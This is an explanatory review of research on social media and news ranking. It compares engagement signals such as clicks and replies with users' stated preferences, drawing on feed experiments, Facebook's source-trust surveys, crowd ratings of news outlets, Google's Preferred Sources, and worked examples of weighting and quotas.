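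Replies were only 6.8% of participants' engagement, but X weighted them heavily. If 6.8% of a typical user's actions are replies and the rest are likes, replies make up about two thirds of the total score with the weights from 2023, and about two fifths with the reply weight of 5.0 that X published in August 2026.

However, the evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had 961 engagements from 149 people, and 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies, divided between two parties. They also appear to have compared each person's values with a single set of amplification estimates for the whole sample. If so, the negative correlations would show that X tended to promote values its users ranked low, but not that it had learned what each user was angry about. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

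People's values are also only a rough guide to what they want in a feed. Someone who cares deeply about nature may not want to read about it on X, and someone who ranks security low may still want to know about a crime nearby. Milli and colleagues asked people about particular tweets, which comes closer to measuring a stated preference about the feed itself.

X has changed its ranking since both studies. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, acknowledges that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to attract attention. He says X had recently given the reply prediction a 15-fold boost for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The claim comes without published data, but the change fits the idea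 that replying to a friend means something different from replying to a stranger.

Another remedy is to let users set the values themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users weight the same kinds of values, and reports experiments on them with 141 and 250 people. The resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could create "value echo chambers", and Milli and colleagues' re-ranking raises the same concern about politics.

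### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers outside X can observe its ranking but can't replace it. On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed, so a team led by William Brady at Northwestern University could assign people to different ranking systems at random. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which the team published in *Nature* in 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used one of three feeds:

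- The engagement-based feed imitated the ranking on platforms such as X and Facebook.
- The chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- The "diversified extremity" feed reduced the influence of extreme users and of people who post constantly.

The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The engagement-based feed contained more toxic political posts than the chronological feed, and more posts that were moralising, emotional or about the user's own group. The largest increases were in moral outrage and political content, at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% probably refers to outrage. Participants with the engagement-based feed also perceived more dislike of the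 other party among people in their network.

The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one. The significance of this result depends on how the feed worked, which the two sources describe differently. According to Northwestern University, the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, in which case a less toxic feed was the intended result. Kellogg Insight reports that it only reduced the prominence of the most dominant accounts and did not select posts by content. If so, the result is more interesting, because it means a small number of accounts supply much of the toxicity that engagement-based ranking promotes.

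After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they posted, liked or shared.

However, Bluesky's users lean left, and their candidate had just lost the election when the experiment ran. The engagement-based feed was showing them far more politics, so they may have enjoyed the other feed because it offered some relief. The same feed might have no advantage in a month with less political news. The researchers also built the engagement-based feed themselves, and a company with years of data on each user could probably make one that people enjoy more.

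Few participants engaged with toxic posts in any of the feeds. Small groups at the edges of the network did most of the posting and engaging. When a system ranks posts by total engagement, these groups can determine what everyone else sees, much as Kim and colleagues' interviewees suspected. In that case, part of the gap between engagement and stated preferences exists because the two measures come from different people.

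### Hiding toxic posts

George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured engagement and welfare separately in an experiment that one of them describes in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen part of the group for six weeks.

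People whose extension hid toxic content spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and an engagement index combining time, clicks, posts and advertising views across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They spent some of that time on other platforms, such as Reddit.

The extension hid anything that a classifier expected at least two in ten people to call toxic, so it removed many posts that most people would have found acceptable. Hiding comments also shortens discussions, which could reduce the time people spend on them whatever the tone. The 9% may therefore overstate how much people are drawn to toxicity itself.

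To find out whether users were worse off, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 other people. They varied the toxicity of the posts and recorded whether participants clicked to see the comments. To measure welfare, they asked how much money participants would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. People who find such posts unpleasant should ask for more money than people who enjoy them.

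People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click on the comments. The effect on the price they asked was mixed, and some toxic posts reduced welfare. Clicking on the comments was therefore often a sign of curiosity and little evidence that the person wanted more. But the prices came from different people in a different setting, so they can't show whether the Facebook users who spent 9% less time there missed that time.

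### What users gave up

The largest of these experiments had less encouraging results than the one on Bluesky. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings or left the platform's own ranking in place. Some of the alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. Another alternative added news from credible outlets.

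On average, the five alternative feeds slightly reduced hostility between the parties. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not detectably change. Participants didn't know which ranking they had, so their reports are better evidence than those of Kim and colleagues' interviewees, who said they preferred feeds they had built themselves.

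Enjoyment may also be too narrow a test. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. The paper's example is a reader who would enjoy a sensational political opinion piece but ideally wants even-handed reporting. People were less likely to choose the recommendations based on their ideals and enjoyed them less, but they felt their time was better spent, were willing to pay more for the service and were more inclined to use it again.

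| Study | Alternative to the usual ranking | Effect on engagement | What users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Newest tweets from followed accounts | Not measured | Political tweets slightly more wanted, tweets overall slightly less wanted, and less happiness as well as less anger |
| Northwestern University | Less influence for extreme users | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment after the election |
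| ProMarket | Toxic posts hidden | About 9% less time on Facebook | Mixed effects on the price people asked to read similar posts |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings meant to improve public discussion | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | Slightly worse experiences, no change in well-being |
| *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* | Recommendations based on ideals | Recommendations chosen less often | Less enjoyment, but time better spent |

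Ranking less by engagement can therefore take away something users value, usually a little enjoyment. The loss was small where researchers could measure it in a real feed, and it depended on what replaced the usual ranking. A chronological feed, for example, uses none of the platform's data on a user's interests, so it shows fewer of the tweets that people want as well as fewer of those that make them angry.

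Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which survey answer we trust. Asking people whether they enjoyed a recommendation can produce the opposite answer from asking whether their time was well spent. A platform that surveys its users would have to choose between these questions, and the choice would affect the ranking.

None of the field experiments ranked a live feed by what its users said they wanted. Brady's team decided that extreme users should have less influence, and Stray and colleagues chose their rankings with the help of expert judges. Milli and colleagues did use stated preferences, but nobody scrolled through the resulting feed. Stated-preference ranking would involve relying less on engagement and more on what users say they want, and the field experiments tested only the first of these changes.

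### From hostility to source quality

One of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested comes close to raising source quality. For 1,444 people, the extension inserted news posts from 95 credible, politically varied outlets, matched to each person's interests. This ranking by itself significantly reduced hostility between the parties. But the reported effects on time and user experience are averages over all five, so they don't show whether people minded the extra news. The extension also left posts from unreliable outlets in place, and the researchers hadn't asked participants whether they wanted more news.

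Milli and colleagues found about 40 links per 100 tweets in the chronological timelines and about 10 in the engagement timelines. They report that the engagement ranking cut tweets from news outlets more than those from any other accounts, probably because outlets post so often that they fill a chronological feed. Switching to a chronological timeline would therefore bring users much more news from outlets they follow, but it would raise source quality only if those outlets were reliable.

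Findings about the tone of posts do not apply directly to their reliability. A feed that removes upsetting posts could drop an accurate report of a massacre and keep a cheering but false story about a miracle cure. Some of Milli and colleagues' participants who turned down angry political tweets may have been rejecting serious news along with the insults.

Reducing ragebait and improving the quality of news in a feed can conflict. If X gave replies less weight, its feed should contain less ragebait, provided Epstein and colleagues are right about why people reply. But *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* found that high-credibility posts draw relatively more replies, so the same change could make the news in the feed slightly worse.

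Researchers could check some of this without a new experiment, because Milli and colleagues have made their data public. If the links in the tweets are recoverable, researchers could match them with NewsGuard scores and see whether participants answered "yes" more often to tweets from reliable outlets. They could then calculate whether the re-ranked feed had more reliable sources than Twitter's own.

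## Asking users at scale which sources they want or trust

To rank news by stated preferences, a platform would have to ask far more people than any of these experiments did. Facebook and Google have tried something close to this. For several years Facebook surveyed its users about which news outlets they trusted and used the pooled answers to rank posts for everyone. Google now lets each person name outlets they want to see more often in their own search results.

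### What people say should spread

In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues (2024) asked 511 Americans what kinds of content go viral on social media and what kinds should. The sample matched the US population on age, gender and race or ethnicity. Participants thought misinformation, moral outrage and divisive, negative or emotionally intense content were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They wanted accurate, nuanced and educational content to go viral, but thought it was unlikely to. Answers depended only weakly on people's politics, demographics or use of social media.

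Some of this consensus comes from labels such as "misinformation". Hardly anyone would say misinformation should spread, and people who trust a conspiracy site don't regard its stories as misinformation. The question is also about what everybody sees, so a person can think outrage shouldn't go viral and still enjoy reading some, much as Californians voted against the kind of eggs they bought.

The answers do fit Rathje and Van Bavel's argument in *The Psychology of Virality* (2025) that people often don't like the content that spreads most widely. They call this the "paradox of virality" and offer it as a reason not to treat sharing as a revealed preference. The paradox is less surprising given that a post shared by only 2% of its 100,000 viewers still gets 2,000 shares, whatever the other 98% think of it.

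A platform can't rank news with these answers alone, because people who agree that accurate news should spread may disagree about which outlets are accurate. It would have to ask about outlets by name.

### Facebook's trust surveys

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would ask users which news sources they trusted. Nieman Lab's *Do you recognize the following websites* (2018) gives the entire survey, which had two questions: whether people recognised certain websites, and how much they trusted each one, with five possible answers from "not at all" to "entirely".

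These questions measure trust, which isn't the same as wanting to see an outlet. Someone may trust a medical journal but not want it in their feed. A survey about trust also doesn't capture people's desire for news that agrees with their politics, except when they trust an outlet for that reason.

Facebook dropped the answers of people who didn't recognise an outlet. The result was the ratio of people who trusted the outlet to people who were familiar with it, Zuckerberg explained in a post quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is Facebook's News Survey*. Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, said the company was looking for outlets trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits. He said trust was a big signal, but only for publishers that Facebook had data on.

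People have a reason to manipulate surveys that affect ranking. According to Firstpost, Mosseri responded to this concern by saying that Facebook picked a new random sample of users every day and adjusted the results to represent the population. Users couldn't volunteer to rate a publisher, so a group of partisans couldn't just sign up together to skew the results.

Facebook (2018) started using the surveys in the United States that January and had extended them to India and five European countries by July. Zuckerberg said they would change only the balance between outlets, not the amount of news. But the company also cut the amount of news that year. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* recounts that it gave posts from media organisations less priority than posts from friends and family.

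The surveys still affected ranking in 2021. Tobitt (2021), in *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion*, reported that Facebook demoted publishers "broadly untrusted" by its users and boosted those that users trusted. Facebook had not disclosed how much a demotion reduced a publisher's reach, so outsiders could not tell whether the surveys made much difference to what people saw.

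Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended this demotion in March 2023, when it stopped using broad distrust of a publisher as a ranking signal. It gave no reason in the change log of its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. In July 2025 it withdrew fourteen more guidelines. One covered sites with a high "click-gap", meaning they got a suspiciously large share of their traffic from Facebook. Facebook had taken this as a sign that a site was doing well in the feed without earning a reputation elsewhere.

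### Whether a crowd can recognise unreliable outlets

Many journalists and researchers doubted that ordinary users could judge news outlets. In a study published in 2019, the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this by asking Facebook's questions in two surveys, with 1,010 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 970 through Lucid, a survey company.

Participants rated 60 websites, 20 of each kind. Some were mainstream outlets. Others were "hyper-partisan" sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, which give misleading accounts of real events. The rest were "fake news" sites that publish mostly invented stories. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the average ratings from one of the surveys, on a scale where 1 is "not at all", 2 is "barely" and 3 is "somewhat":

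| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyper-partisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Trust ratings are fairly low throughout this table, but a ranking system needs only their order. When Pennycook and Rand weighted the two parties equally, all but one of the mainstream outlets scored higher than every hyper-partisan or fake site. Republicans trusted MSNBC more than Breitbart, and Democrats trusted Fox News more than Daily Kos. The balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

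That correlation may overstate how well the crowd makes fine judgements. Famous newspapers differ so much from sites that invent stories that telling the two apart is enough to produce a high correlation. If the kind of site explained 90% of the variation in both sets of ratings, the correlation would be 0.90 even if the crowd and the fact-checkers agreed on nothing else. The crowd's ranking of the mainstream outlets would then be worthless. MIT News draws a similar practical conclusion, that crowd ratings should work well for demoting the worst sites and less well for identifying the best.

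Braghieri and colleagues' participants were poor judges of how reliable their own pages were, which seems hard to reconcile with the crowd's competence. But their task was easier to get wrong, because most of their pages were fairly reliable and they had to say how reliable. Averaging the crowd's answers also removes much of the error that individuals make.

### The trouble with unfamiliar outlets

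Pennycook and Rand found that Facebook's decision to drop people who didn't recognise an outlet made the ratings much less useful. Rand explained to MIT News that most people who know fake news sites like them. The table illustrates the problem using three invented outlets and a survey of 1,000 people.

| Outlet | Recognise it | Trust it | Trust among those who recognise it | Trust among everyone |
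|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 900 | 540 | 60% | 54% |
| Conspiracy site | 50 | 30 | 60% | 3% |
| Good local newspaper | 50 | 45 | 90% | 4.5% |

Facebook's ratio can't separate the national newspaper from the conspiracy site. Counting everyone separates them easily, but gives the good local newspaper almost as bad a score as the conspiracy site. In Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018), Rand says that counting everyone keeps out both bad sites and good unknown ones, while Facebook's method lets both in. Facebook's requirement that trust be broad might have helped keep out the conspiracy site if its 30 admirers all read the same sort of thing.

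Rand's preferred remedy was to show people a random selection of an outlet's articles before they rate it. Another is to have people judge articles without seeing the source, then average the results for each outlet. This avoids the effect of a familiar name, but not every article can be judged quickly. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* started with 796 links obtained from Facebook and excluded 299 because neither the headline nor the opening made a factual claim.

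### Whether people game the ratings

Participants in an academic survey have no reason to exaggerate. If they knew their answers would affect what others see on Facebook, they might claim to trust outlets on their own side or distrust the other side's, whatever they really thought. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, tested this with 984 Americans, each of whom rated 30 websites from a list of 89.

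The researchers told a random half of participants that they would share the overall results with Facebook, aiming to show more people content from highly trusted sites. The other half rated the sites without being told this, so their ratings also served as a replication of the 2019 study. The table shows how closely each group's ratings matched those of fact-checkers on the 60 sites that fact-checkers had rated.

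| Correlation with fact-checkers | Not told about Facebook | Told about Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties, weighted equally | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Democrats | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Republicans | 0.73 | 0.69 |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. Across all 89 sites, participants rated mainstream outlets 0.74 points higher than the others on the five-point scale. Telling participants about Facebook reduced that difference by an estimated 0.02 points, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 0.13. So gaming could have reduced the crowd's ability to tell the sites apart by up to about a sixth, but the reduction was probably much smaller.

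Participants showed some sign of answering strategically. For each site, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand measured polarisation as the difference between the average ratings of Democrats and Republicans. It was slightly higher among participants who knew about Facebook (p = 0.035), although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The exaggerations were about equal and opposite, so they roughly cancelled out in the crowd's overall ratings. If Republicans raise an outlet's score by 0.2 and Democrats lower it by 0.2, the balanced average stays the same, but if only one party exaggerates, it moves by 0.1. A platform would therefore need to keep checking that the effect was symmetrical, especially during an election.

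The participants were also answering researchers who promised to pass on the results. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that people might exaggerate more if Facebook itself asked them. The experiment tested only invited raters, so it provides no evidence that a system open to volunteers or automated accounts would be reliable.

Whether a site was mainstream explained only about 8% of the variation in individual ratings, because people differ in how trusting they are and in which outlets they like. Each site had about 330 raters on average, and averaging their ratings cancels most of these differences. It can't cancel the effect of familiarity, because nearly everyone shares it. Participants recognised only 30% of the sites they saw and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest. When the researchers accounted for whether a person recognised a site, the advantage of mainstream outlets fell by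 more than half, from 0.74 points to 0.34.

Republicans distinguished mainstream outlets from unreliable sites about half as sharply as Democrats did, because they trusted the mainstream outlets less, not because they trusted the unreliable sites more. A feed ranked by pooled ratings would therefore show many Republicans more of the outlets they already distrust.

### Google's Preferred Sources

Google's Preferred Sources feature lets each user choose their own outlets for Top Stories, the block of news links that appears in search results when a topic is in the news. A user taps a star beside the block, searches for outlets and adds them to a list. According to Google's documentation for website owners, articles from a chosen site are then more likely to appear in that user's Top Stories, with a "preferred" badge.

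The feature started in the United States and India in August 2025 and has grown quickly. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counts four occasions on which Google has disclosed how many different sites people have chosen:

| Date | Sites chosen | What changed around then |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nearly 90,000 | Available in English worldwide |
| April 2026 | Over 200,000 | Available in all supported languages |
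| May 2026 | Over 345,000 | Extended to AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| August 2026 | Over 600,000 | One-click button for publishers' own pages |

These totals are counts of sites. A site is included if even one person chooses it, possibly its owner, so the totals don't measure how many people use the feature. But people have chosen far more sites than anyone has rated. Even the long list of rated sites that Mosleh and colleagues used has less than 2% as many. Many of the unrated sites are probably blogs and hobby sites rather than news outlets, and the rated outlets may well account for most of the choices people make.

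AI Overviews are summaries that Google's AI writes at the top of some results, and AI Mode gives conversational answers with fewer links. Press Gazette reports that users' choices influence which sources Google draws on for both. In its documentation, Google says only that a chosen site "can be highlighted" there with the badge.

Google has also begun to collect other kinds of stated preference. In August 2026, Loew (2026) announced in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* that users of Discover, the feed of articles in Google's app, would be able to describe in their own words what they wanted more or less of. Google would adjust the feed at once and save the request. Discover has no search query, so this is closer than anything in Top Stories to ranking a social media feed by stated preference. In December 2025, Stein and Zaidi (2025) said in *Supporting the web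 with new features and partnerships* that Google would give priority to links from publications a user subscribes to, starting in its Gemini app. Subscribers have paid for those outlets, so a subscription is stronger evidence of what they value than a tap on a star.

People can add as many preferred sources as they like, so a list of 30 outlets has the same weakness as 30 likes.

### What twice as many clicks can mean

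Google says that choosing a site roughly doubles clicks on it, which would suggest that people read the sources they say they want, but the company has described the result in different ways. Google's *Preferred Sources in Top Stories is now available in English* (2025) says that people who pick a source click to that site "twice as much on average". In April, *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026) said that readers are twice as likely to click through to a site after marking it. By May, PPC Land reported a version in which people were twice as likely to click on links with the badge as on links without it. The April wording compares the same reader before and after marking a site, while the May wording compares different links.

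If the comparison is with the reader's earlier behaviour, extra display could explain the whole increase in clicks. Suppose a newspaper appears in Top Stories for 20 of a reader's 100 searches, and the reader clicks on it one in every ten times it appears, making 2 clicks. The reader then adds it to the list, and it appears for 40 of the next 100 searches. If they still click one time in ten, they make 4 clicks, twice as many as before, even though they like the newspaper no more than they did.

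If the comparison is between links, the badge and the link's position could both attract clicks, as position and like counts did in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment. People also tend to choose sites they already read. Someone who has always clicked on their favourite newspaper twice as often as on others will match Google's figure as soon as they choose it. Their choice then agrees with their clicks, but perhaps only because they listed an existing habit.

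The people who choose sources are also unusual. They care enough about news sources to find the star, or are loyal enough to an outlet to respond when it asks. The data leave out people who say they want better news but never get round to changing a setting, and these are the people in whom we'd expect a gap between stated preferences and engagement.

Even if readers did visit the sources they picked twice as often, their clicks could still differ widely from their stated preferences. For example, a reader who picks one investigative site might go from one visit a month to two while clicking on celebrity stories 50 times. Agreement between clicks and stated preferences depends on each source's share of a person's clicks, and doubling a very small number of visits hardly changes those shares.

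Google could run a much better test by waiting a month, for a random half of new choices, before showing the chosen site more often or adding the badge. Clicks per appearance during that month, at the same position in the list, would show whether readers favour their chosen sites even without the badge or extra appearances. The difference between the two halves would show how much those add. To learn about source quality, Google would also need reliability scores for the sites, which the news app audit described earlier lacked too.

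### Publishers ask to be chosen

Within weeks of the launch, ABC7 Chicago's *Google launches new 'preferred sources' feature* (2025) urged readers to make the station their "go-to source for news". Google encourages such campaigns by giving publishers badges and links to use in newsletters and social media posts. Since August 2026 it has also offered a button that adds a publisher's site while a reader is on one of its pages. Press Gazette found the *Telegraph*, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mail* using the new feature.

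Publishers have good reason to compete for these choices, because a place on a reader's list offers some protection against losing search traffic. Press Gazette cites a study of eight leading British publishers whose visits from Google Search fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025, as Google showed more AI summaries.

Choices prompted by these campaigns reflect past exposure as much as considered wishes, as old Facebook follows do. A button on the *Guardian*'s pages reaches only people who are already reading the *Guardian*, often because a search engine or a feed sent them there. An outlet that a reader would like better but has never visited can't reach that reader this way. The interface that Braghieri and colleagues tested on Facebook, by contrast, showed people outlets they didn't yet follow.

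This process does not favour reliable publishers. Any site that publishes fresh content is eligible, according to PPC Land. An unreliable site with devoted readers may get onto their lists more easily than a respectable newspaper whose readers feel little attachment to it.

### Choosing for oneself and rating for everyone

If readers chose their own sources, reader C in the earlier table, who both clicks on and asks for unreliable outlets, would keep seeing them. A pooled trust rating would rank those outlets lower in C's feed, despite C's clicks and stated wishes. Both methods would raise source quality for reader B, who clicks on unreliable outlets but asks for reliable ones. The methods conflict only for readers who trust outlets that others distrust, or who knowingly want such outlets.

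A list of preferred sources helps only the people who make one, while a pooled rating applies to every user and needs answers from only a few hundred people per outlet.

Google can let anyone choose any site because a foolish or dishonest choice affects only the person who makes it, whereas Facebook had to select its raters at random because each answer changed what other people saw. A small outlet, such as a site for beekeepers or for one neighbourhood, can be on the Google list of everyone who cares about it, while a survey of the general public would find that hardly anyone has heard of it.

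Pooled ratings do not clearly penalise outlets that divide the parties. In the MIT News figures, Fox News averages 2.8 when the two parties have equal weight, compared with 2.6 for mainstream outlets as a whole. In a simple average, high trust from one party can offset low trust from the other. When Facebook announced its plan, one commentator suggested that its emphasis on broad trust would count against Fox, which many people trust most and many others trust least. That would happen only under a rule that required some minimum of trust from both parties.

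With a pooled score, the company also decides how much the score counts. Facebook also had an internal score for publishers called "news ecosystem quality". Several days after the US election of November 2020, Facebook gave this score more weight, and traffic to CNN, NPR and the *New York Times* rose. Deccan Herald reported that Facebook had reversed the change by mid-December. Users had not asked for either decision, and their preferences had presumably stayed the same.

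Whether a platform may override a reader's wishes depends partly on whom the news affects. Someone who reads false stories about a vaccine may put only themselves at risk, but sharing those stories with thousands of people puts others at risk too. Rathje and colleagues' participants said that misinformation shouldn't go viral, but someone could agree with that and still think that a reader who asks for a conspiracy site by name should be able to see it.

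## How a ranking system can use clicks, allocated budgets or both

A platform can use both a person's clicks and their stated preferences to build a single feed. It can add the two together to score each post, or it can use the stated preferences to reserve part of the feed for each source.

In an invented example, a reader's feed draws on three outlets, of which A is reliable, B is moderately reliable and C is unreliable. Over a month, 25% of the reader's clicks go to A, 30% to B and 45% to C. When the platform asks the reader to divide ten coins among the outlets, they give six to A, three to B and one to C.

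### Adding clicks and coins together

The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average:

$$\text{score}=(1-w)\times\text{click share}+w\times\text{coin share}.$$

The weight $w$ runs from 0, which is pure engagement-based ranking, to 1, which is pure stated-preference ranking.

| Weight on coins ($w$) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | C, B, A |
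| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 | C, A, B |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 | A, C, B |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A, B, C |

A's score is $0.25+0.35w$ and C's is $0.45-0.35w$, while B's stays at 0.30 because its click and coin shares are the same. As $w$ rises, A overtakes B at about 0.14 and C at about 0.29, and B overtakes C at about 0.43.

A modest weight on coins is enough to put the reliable outlet first, even though the reader clicks on the unreliable one nearly twice as often. With a weight below 0.14, a company could truthfully say that its ranking takes users' wishes into account and still rank these outlets in the same order as it would by clicks alone.

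These thresholds make sense only because clicks and coins are each measured as shares that add up to 1. Real systems add up predictions on very different scales. For example, the predicted chance of a click might vary between 1% and 3% from post to post, while the predicted chance of a favourable survey answer varies between 40% and 80%. With equal weights, the ranking would then depend almost entirely on the survey predictions.

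Companies also find it hard to work out which weights are best. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. The participants described ranking formulas with hundreds of terms and adjustments. A company needs a large, long experiment to learn how one weight affects whether people keep using its platform, so it can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights.

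### Reserving places for each source

In the example, the score ranks outlets, but a feed consists of posts. If each outlet has 20 posts available and nothing else affects the ranking, the outlet with the highest score fills a 20-post feed. At a weight of 0.2, the reader sees 20 posts from C, and at 0.4 they see 20 from A, although they asked for neither feed.

A quota avoids this by treating the coins as shares of the feed. In a feed of 20 posts, six coins for A, three for B and one for C become 12 posts from A, six from B and two from C. A quota based on clicks would give them five, six and nine posts. Treating coins as shares also fits the task that Kim and colleagues set, in which one coin stood for 10% of a person's ideal feed.

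The reader gave coins to A as a whole, so the coins can't determine which 12 of its posts to include. A platform could use coins to decide how many posts each outlet gets and predicted clicks to choose among that outlet's posts. The reader would get the lively stories from A, and A wouldn't lose places to C whenever C published something livelier.

A quota also gives the reader less reason to exaggerate. Suppose the platform uses the combined score with a weight of 0.2. If the reader answers honestly, C ranks first. If the reader puts all ten coins on A, A scores 0.40 and C scores 0.36, so A ranks first. Readers who notice that their coins have little effect on the ranking will learn to overstate their wishes. Under a quota, the same exaggeration would fill the whole feed with A, which is more of A than this reader wants.

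Quotas have their own problems. If A publishes only five stories a day, the platform has to leave some of A's places empty, fill them with old stories or give them to another outlet. Ten coins are also too few for a person who likes 40 outlets. A quota fixes the number of posts but not their position, so two posts from C at the top could get more attention than several from A further down. The platform could avoid this by applying the quota to every ten posts, with six from A, three from B and one from C.

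Stray and colleagues tested something like a quota by adding news from credible outlets to people's feeds until news made up as much as 15% of what they saw, or three posts in a feed of 20. Users rated their experiences on the platforms 0.068 standard deviations worse, a small effect but larger than the average of 0.038 for the five rankings in the experiment. They also did no better on questions about the news.

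The researchers don't know why the experience worsened. They suggest that news is often unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones users valued. But these users had not asked for more news, so their reaction is a poor guide to how people would feel about a quota they set themselves.

### Predicting the answers people never gave

Early recommendation systems relied on stated preferences, such as the star ratings that Netflix customers gave to films. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* explains that designers turned to clicks and purchases because they struggled to get people to rate everything they read or watched.

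Stated preferences are still scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The system shows a one-question survey on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click. That is fewer than 100 answers per million views, while every view produces data on how long the person watched.

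A platform therefore needs a model that predicts how people would have answered. In the example, the reader has given coins to A, B and C but has never considered D, a local newspaper. The model could estimate D's share from the coins of similar readers who know D, or from this reader's coins for similar outlets. Most of the "stated preferences" in a large ranking system are such estimates, and they can be inaccurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues' workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers.

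Facebook's ranking formula for Reels, its short videos, includes predicted answers to a survey question. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict whether the answer will be favourable from the main system's predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviour. Its output raises or lowers the video's score.

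Viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time when Facebook's older rules identified a video as matching their interests. The new model raised this to 63.2%, a substantial improvement, but more than a third of the matches it identifies are still wrong.

Li and colleagues combine the signals at an earlier stage, while the ranking model is learning. They had found that a few survey answers make hardly any difference to a model that also learns from an enormous amount of behaviour. They therefore gave it a small additional component that learns only from the surveys. The main model can use what this component has learned, but the behavioural data can't overwrite it. Training also uses pairs of videos with different survey answers, and pushes the main model to rank the more satisfying one higher. The whole system learns by reducing a weighted sum of errors:

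$$L=L_{\text{behaviour}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{survey}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{pairs}}.$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ play a similar role to $w$ in the example, but they are harder for an outsider to interpret because they influence what the model learns and never appear in a post's final score.

The choice of whom to survey also matters. Kuaishou's survey appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so it misses people who scrolled past immediately. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta showed surveys at random, whether or not people had watched. This captures the opinions of people who weren't interested, which a system needs in order to learn what to leave out.

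Answers also go out of date. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said of other users that "some days they might be feeling liberal, other days something else". A platform can ask again every few months and give old answers less weight, but each new request interrupts the user. The platform then has to decide whether a changed answer reflects a lasting shift in what someone wants or a passing mood.

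### When position earns the clicks

Click data can be misleading even when there is plenty of it. The reader in the example may click most on C because C appears at the top of the feed. In an extreme case, the top place would always get 45% of the clicks, the middle place 30% and the bottom place 25%, whichever outlet was there. A feed in the order C, B, A would then produce exactly the click shares in the example, even though the reader was no more inclined to click on one outlet than another.

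If the platform ranks only by clicks, this order will never change. But if it ranks A first for a month, A will get 45% of the clicks and stay first, so the clicks seem to support whichever order the platform uses.

Even a small weight on coins can break the loop. The table shows the same reader with a coin weight of 0.25, which is too low to put A first in the original calculation. The platform updates the order after each round, and the click shares change to match the new positions.

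| Round | Click shares (A, B, C) | Scores (A, B, C) | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.34, 0.30, 0.36 | C, A, B |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.36 | A, C, B |
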